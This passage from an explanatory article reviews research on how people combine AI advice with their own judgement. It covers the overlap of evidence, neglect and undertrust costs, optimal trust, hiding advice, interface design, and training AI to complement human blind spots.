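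How much people add to this arrangement depends on the AI. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used their first-stage data to predict the results if the AI were GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer OpenAI model, with web search. Sol alone is right 86.4% of the time. People who saw its probabilities and decided every statement would be right 83.0% of the time. The best arrangement would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but would be right only 86.7% of the time. That 0.3-point lead over Sol alone is doubtful, because when the researchers checked 20 statements that Sol had apparently got wrong, they found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12 of them.

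### Hiding advice in some cases

An organisation can also keep the person in charge and choose which cases come with advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define the value of showing advice on a case as the drop in people's expected error:

$$\text{value of showing} = \text{error without advice} - \text{error with advice}$$

The same person can't judge a case afresh both with and without advice, so the researchers use data in which some people judged each case with the advice and others judged it without. They use this data to predict the value of showing advice on new cases. They prove that the best policy is to show advice where this value is positive and, if there is a limit on how often to show it, where it is largest. A policy based on poor predictions can do worse than never showing advice, though the possible loss shrinks as the predictions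 improve.

On benchmark datasets, the learned policy beat both always showing advice and never showing it. In two studies with real users, it did better than letting people decide when to see the advice, or about equally well, depending on the task. People followed advice less when it appeared automatically than when they had asked for it, which may have limited the policy's performance.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky found no such benefit from hiding advice. In their data, the best policy was to show the AI's full probability on every statement that people decided. They cite a 2022 study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which a less precise AI led to higher overall accuracy because people put in more effort. Their own participants also put in less effort when the AI was certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement than when it was undecided, but this did little harm. So hiding advice seems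 worth trying where good advice makes people careless or where the advice itself is often misleading. The MIT model can account for the second reason but not the first, because it holds the person's evidence fixed.

### What accuracy leaves out

Kong and colleagues based their estimates of behaviour on online workers answering test questions. They warn that these estimates may not apply in medicine or hiring, where a mistaken recommendation to automate could cause harm. They present the rule as a starting point that needs extensive testing in each field.

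Even a correct recommendation would be based only on accuracy, which counts all errors as equally bad. In an invented example, an AI alone makes 100 errors over 1,000 scans, 60 of them missed cancers, while a doctor with the AI makes 120 errors, 30 of them missed cancers. The rule would recommend using the AI alone. But if one missed cancer is as bad as ten false alarms, the AI's errors are as bad as 640 false alarms and the doctor's are as bad as 390. An organisation could weight errors this way in the comparison, provided it can agree on the weights.

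Accountability is harder to express in a formula. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky included arrangements without automation because society may prefer that people make the final decision, possibly even in fact-checking. In this task, the best arrangement without automation was 2.6 points less accurate than the best with it.

Automation can also weaken people's skills, because a doctor who no longer reads routine scans gets less practice. Under full automation, people stop giving answers, so if the AI got worse or the cases changed, an organisation would have no up-to-date measure of how well people do. Kong and colleagues' rule doesn't account for either problem, because it compares accuracies at a single point in time.

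### Splitting the lost accuracy in two

If people stay in charge, the next remedy is to change how they weigh the advice. Kong and colleagues split the accuracy a person loses, compared with a Bayes-rational person, into a neglect cost and an undertrust cost. Write A(α̂, β̂) for the team's accuracy when the person has awareness α̂ and trust β̂. Then

$$\underbrace{A(1,1) - A(\hat\alpha,\hat\beta)}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{A(1,1) - A(\hat\alpha,1)}_{\text{neglect cost}} + \underbrace{A(\hat\alpha,1) - A(\hat\alpha,\hat\beta)}_{\text{undertrust cost}}$$

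The equation always holds, because the right-hand side subtracts A(α̂, 1) and adds it back. The substantive claims in Proposition 3.4 are about the signs of the two costs. The neglect cost is never negative, since no one is more accurate than the Bayes-rational person. The undertrust cost is guaranteed not to be negative only if trust is at most 1 and the AI is at least as capable as the person.

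The condition matters, as two cases show. In both, the person has a capability of 1, ignores overlap and has a trust of 0.5:

| AI's capability | Overlap | Neglect cost (points) | Undertrust cost (points) | Total loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 50% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 1.24 |
| 0.4 | 90% | 0.92 | −0.70 | 0.22 |

Low trust causes most of the loss with the strong AI, but it helps with the weak one because it undoes three-quarters of the damage from double counting.

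The split can mislead anyone choosing a remedy. Kong and colleagues calculate the neglect cost of 0.92 points in the second row for someone with a trust of 1. The person in that row has a trust of 0.5 and, if that stayed the same, would gain only 0.20 points by learning about the overlap, because their wariness already prevents most of the loss from ignoring it.

### How much trust is best?

A person who ignores overlap does best with a trust of τ_H(1 − λ)/(τ_H − λτ_A). This is the weight a Bayes-rational person puts on the AI's evidence divided by the weight they put on their own. When the prior is even, matching this ratio is enough to give the same answers as the Bayes-rational person.

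For the AI with a capability of 0.4 and 90% overlap, the best level of trust is 0.16. Lowering trust from 1 to 0.16 would raise accuracy from 75.2% to 76.1%, but the person could reach 76.0% without seeing the advice. So when advice does harm, using the best level of trust is barely better than withholding the advice.

Whenever there is some overlap, the best trust is below 1 (undertrust) if the AI is less capable than the person and above 1 (overtrust) if it is more capable. This follows from comparing the top and bottom of the fraction, and it holds whether people ignore the overlap or allow for part of it. For the ChatBench workers, the direct overlap estimates imply a best trust of about 1.5 for GPT-4o and 1.9 for Llama if the workers ignored the overlap.

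The advice in MIT's announcement is therefore incomplete. Zewe suggests warning people about the AI to lower their trust when neglect is high, and encouraging them to use it when neglect is low. But suppose someone with full neglect and a trust of 1 works with an AI with a capability of 1.5 and 50% overlap. The best trust is 2, and a warning that cut trust to 0.5 would reduce accuracy by a full point. Whoever issues the warning needs to know which partner is more capable, as well as how much the person double counts.

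When one answer is more common than the other, even the ideal level of trust doesn't make the team as accurate as it could be. The weights have the right ratio but are too large, so the person still relies too little on the prior.

Warning people that an AI is unreliable could be dishonest, because an AI whose best trust is 0.16 may still be reporting its evidence accurately. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky considered the opposite approach, exaggerating the AI's probabilities to offset people's underreaction to them. They point out that the benefit may wear off once people learn that the numbers are inflated. Telling people which evidence the AI has used would be more honest. In Enke and Zimmermann's laboratory task, a hint about the shared source removed most of the double counting, but Kong and colleagues didn't test anything similar with AI advice.

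### A simulated test on ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated how much more accurate teams would be if workers judged better when to trust the chatbot. To do this, they replaced the workers' decisions with a statistical rule, which applied only when a worker's first answer differed from the chatbot's recommendation. The rule used the worker's stated confidence and the chatbot's record on that question over 50 runs to predict which answer was more likely to be right, then submitted it. The researchers always fitted the rule on four-fifths of the data and tested it on the rest.

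| Chatbot | Gain where worker and AI disagreed (points) | Gain over all answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +5.9 | +2.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8b | −3.4 | −1.4 |
| Both | +1.4 | +0.6 |

With GPT-4o, the rule sided with the AI more often than the workers had, and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. With Llama, the weaker chatbot, the rule was less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues explain that the rule used only two crude numbers, while workers could read the chatbot's reasoning and judge whether it made sense. With Llama, that judgment seems to have helped more than better-calibrated trust did.

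The 2.6-point gain is a weak argument for adjusting trust. GPT-4o alone scored 88.4%, so always accepting its recommendation would have beaten the rule by 0.7 points. In the few disagreements where the rule sided with the worker, the AI was right more often than the worker. The rule also relied on the chatbot's record on each question, which no real worker could know.

### Can interfaces change how people use advice?

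Zewe gives the example of an interface that shows a radiologist how uncertain the AI is and prompts them to look for other evidence. In the MIT model, showing uncertainty wouldn't correct neglect, because the AI already reports its confidence exactly and people still double count. Looking for other evidence would help, because it adds information that neither the radiologist nor the AI had used.

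Showing uncertainty is useful when the alternative is an AI that always sounds sure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 210 people, about 42 in each of five conditions, judged whether an AI had placed things correctly in a shared task. They made the best decisions when the AI hedged its messages or when they could see the board. Hedging lowered the AI's apparent confidence from about 86 to 59 on a 100-point scale.

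People found those two conditions the least smooth to work in. The condition that felt smoothest used generic messages, and people there accepted almost everything the AI did. A company that chose an interface by user satisfaction could therefore pick the one that leads to the worst decisions. The experiment also tested an AI that hedged on its own, which is the version a company could deploy. It sounded just as unsure, but it wasn't one of the two best conditions for decision quality.

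The display can be simple. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw one of only three probabilities did as well as people who saw the AI's exact figure.

Another idea is to make people think before they see the advice. Kong and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that this can reduce overreliance on AI. Under the MIT model, reducing reliance helps with a weak, overlapping AI, but it would have hurt the ChatBench workers who used GPT-4o, because they already followed its advice too rarely.

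In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), every participant answered alone first, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation. Their accuracy rose substantially after they saw the AI's answer, but only to 49.8%, and it was 48.8% after the explanation. The researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The odds that a participant switched to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each additional point of initial confidence. These results fit the undertrust described by the model, but they can't show whether answering first caused it, because no comparison group saw the AI's answer straight away. The reported statistics also imply only about 27 participants.

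The drop in effort that thinking first is meant to prevent may also do less harm than it seems to. When Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky showed people the AI's probability, people put in about a tenth less effort. The researchers estimate that this lowered the accuracy of people's own evidence by only 0.1 points overall, but by 2.7 points on statements the AI confidently rated false.

### Too little trust in the AI, or too much in oneself?

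The same experiment suggests that trust in the AI may not be the right thing to adjust. Participants underreacted to the AI, but mostly because they were too sure of their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely false in the first stage, 29% were true. In an equation like the one from the radiology experiment, they gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own a weight of 1.6. If the two sources of evidence are independent, both weights should be 1.

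Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that correcting people's overconfidence in themselves would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 2.2 points for ideal use of the evidence. Correcting their neglect of the AI would add only 0.1 points. Their guess, based on two experiments, is that professionals such as radiologists may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overestimate themselves and are more open to it.

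The MIT model cannot represent this mistake, because it caps the weight on a person's own evidence at 1. Fitting the model to people like these would tend to give a low estimate of their trust in the AI, which would suggest encouraging them to rely on it more. That could work when the prior is even, since doubling the AI's weight has the same effect on the answer as halving the weight on one's own evidence. But people would end up far too confident in the result, which matters when the prior is uneven or when someone else acts on their stated probability.

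Information alone didn't stop participants from underreacting to the AI's probabilities. Before they started, they learned that the probabilities were accurate and answered questions to check that they had understood. They also saw the right answer after every statement, which is the kind of feedback Berger and colleagues recommend.

### Training an AI on what people miss

Adjusting trust can at best make full use of the evidence a team already has, whereas the third remedy changes that evidence by lowering the overlap λ. For a person who ignores overlap, λ appears only in the noise term of the accuracy formula, so lowering it always makes the team more accurate if the AI's capability stays the same.

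A less accurate AI can even make the team more accurate. In the first example, the AI had 8 cues, 6 of them shared, and a neglecting person with a trust of 1 was right 76.9% of the time with its advice. Replacing it with an AI that has only 4 cues, all new to the person, lowers the AI's own accuracy from 73.6% to 67.3% but raises the team's to 79.9%. The best trust is then exactly 1, as it is for any AI without overlap, so the person doesn't need to learn anything about shared evidence.

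Whether reducing overlap helps more than adjusting trust depends on the job. With the ChatBench estimates for GPT-4o, and assuming that workers ignored overlap, the model's formula gives a gain of about 1.6 points from removing all the overlap and about 4.8 from giving workers the best level of trust. These figures are rough because the formula fits the data poorly, but we would expect adjusting trust to help more when overlap and trust are both low. For the weak AI at 90% overlap, the best level of trust adds less than one point, while cutting the overlap to 30% adds almost three.

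Researchers have worked on this kind of training for years. Kong and colleagues cite Bryan Wilder, Eric Horvitz and Ece Kamar's *Learning to Complement Humans* (2020) and several papers on "learning to defer", in which an AI learns which cases to leave to a person. Peng and colleagues cite a 2024 method by Rohan Alur and colleagues, which finds groups of cases that one partner can't tell apart and uses the other partner's judgement on them. Kong and colleagues note that learning to defer treats the way people make decisions as fixed. A developer could in principle use their model to predict how people will combine a new AI's evidence with their own, but Kong and colleagues haven't trained an AI this way.

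All these methods need data about the person and the AI together, as a theorem by Peng and colleagues implies. Suppose an AI is 95% sure of its answer in each of 100 cases and is right in 95 of them. A doctor disagrees with it in eight cases, including all five that it got wrong. The AI's 95% confidence is accurate over all 100 cases, but it is right in only three of the eight where the doctor disagrees.

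A developer needs many cases, each with a known answer, a person's unaided judgement and the AI's judgement. These data go out of date as a radiologist learns from the AI's advice and starts to use the same evidence as the AI. A new radiologist may also make different mistakes from the one whose mistakes shaped the training.

An AI that concentrates on what people usually miss may also be bad at catching their occasional oversights. In the model, repeating evidence the person already has is worthless, because the person never overlooks any of it. But a tired radiologist might overlook an obvious fracture, and an AI trained to leave such fractures to radiologists might not catch it. Peng and colleagues suggest a division of labour that deals with this risk, in which either the person or the AI makes the decisions and the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Their theorem guarantees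 that this is safe only if the one stepping in does so when completely certain, and is never wrong when certain.
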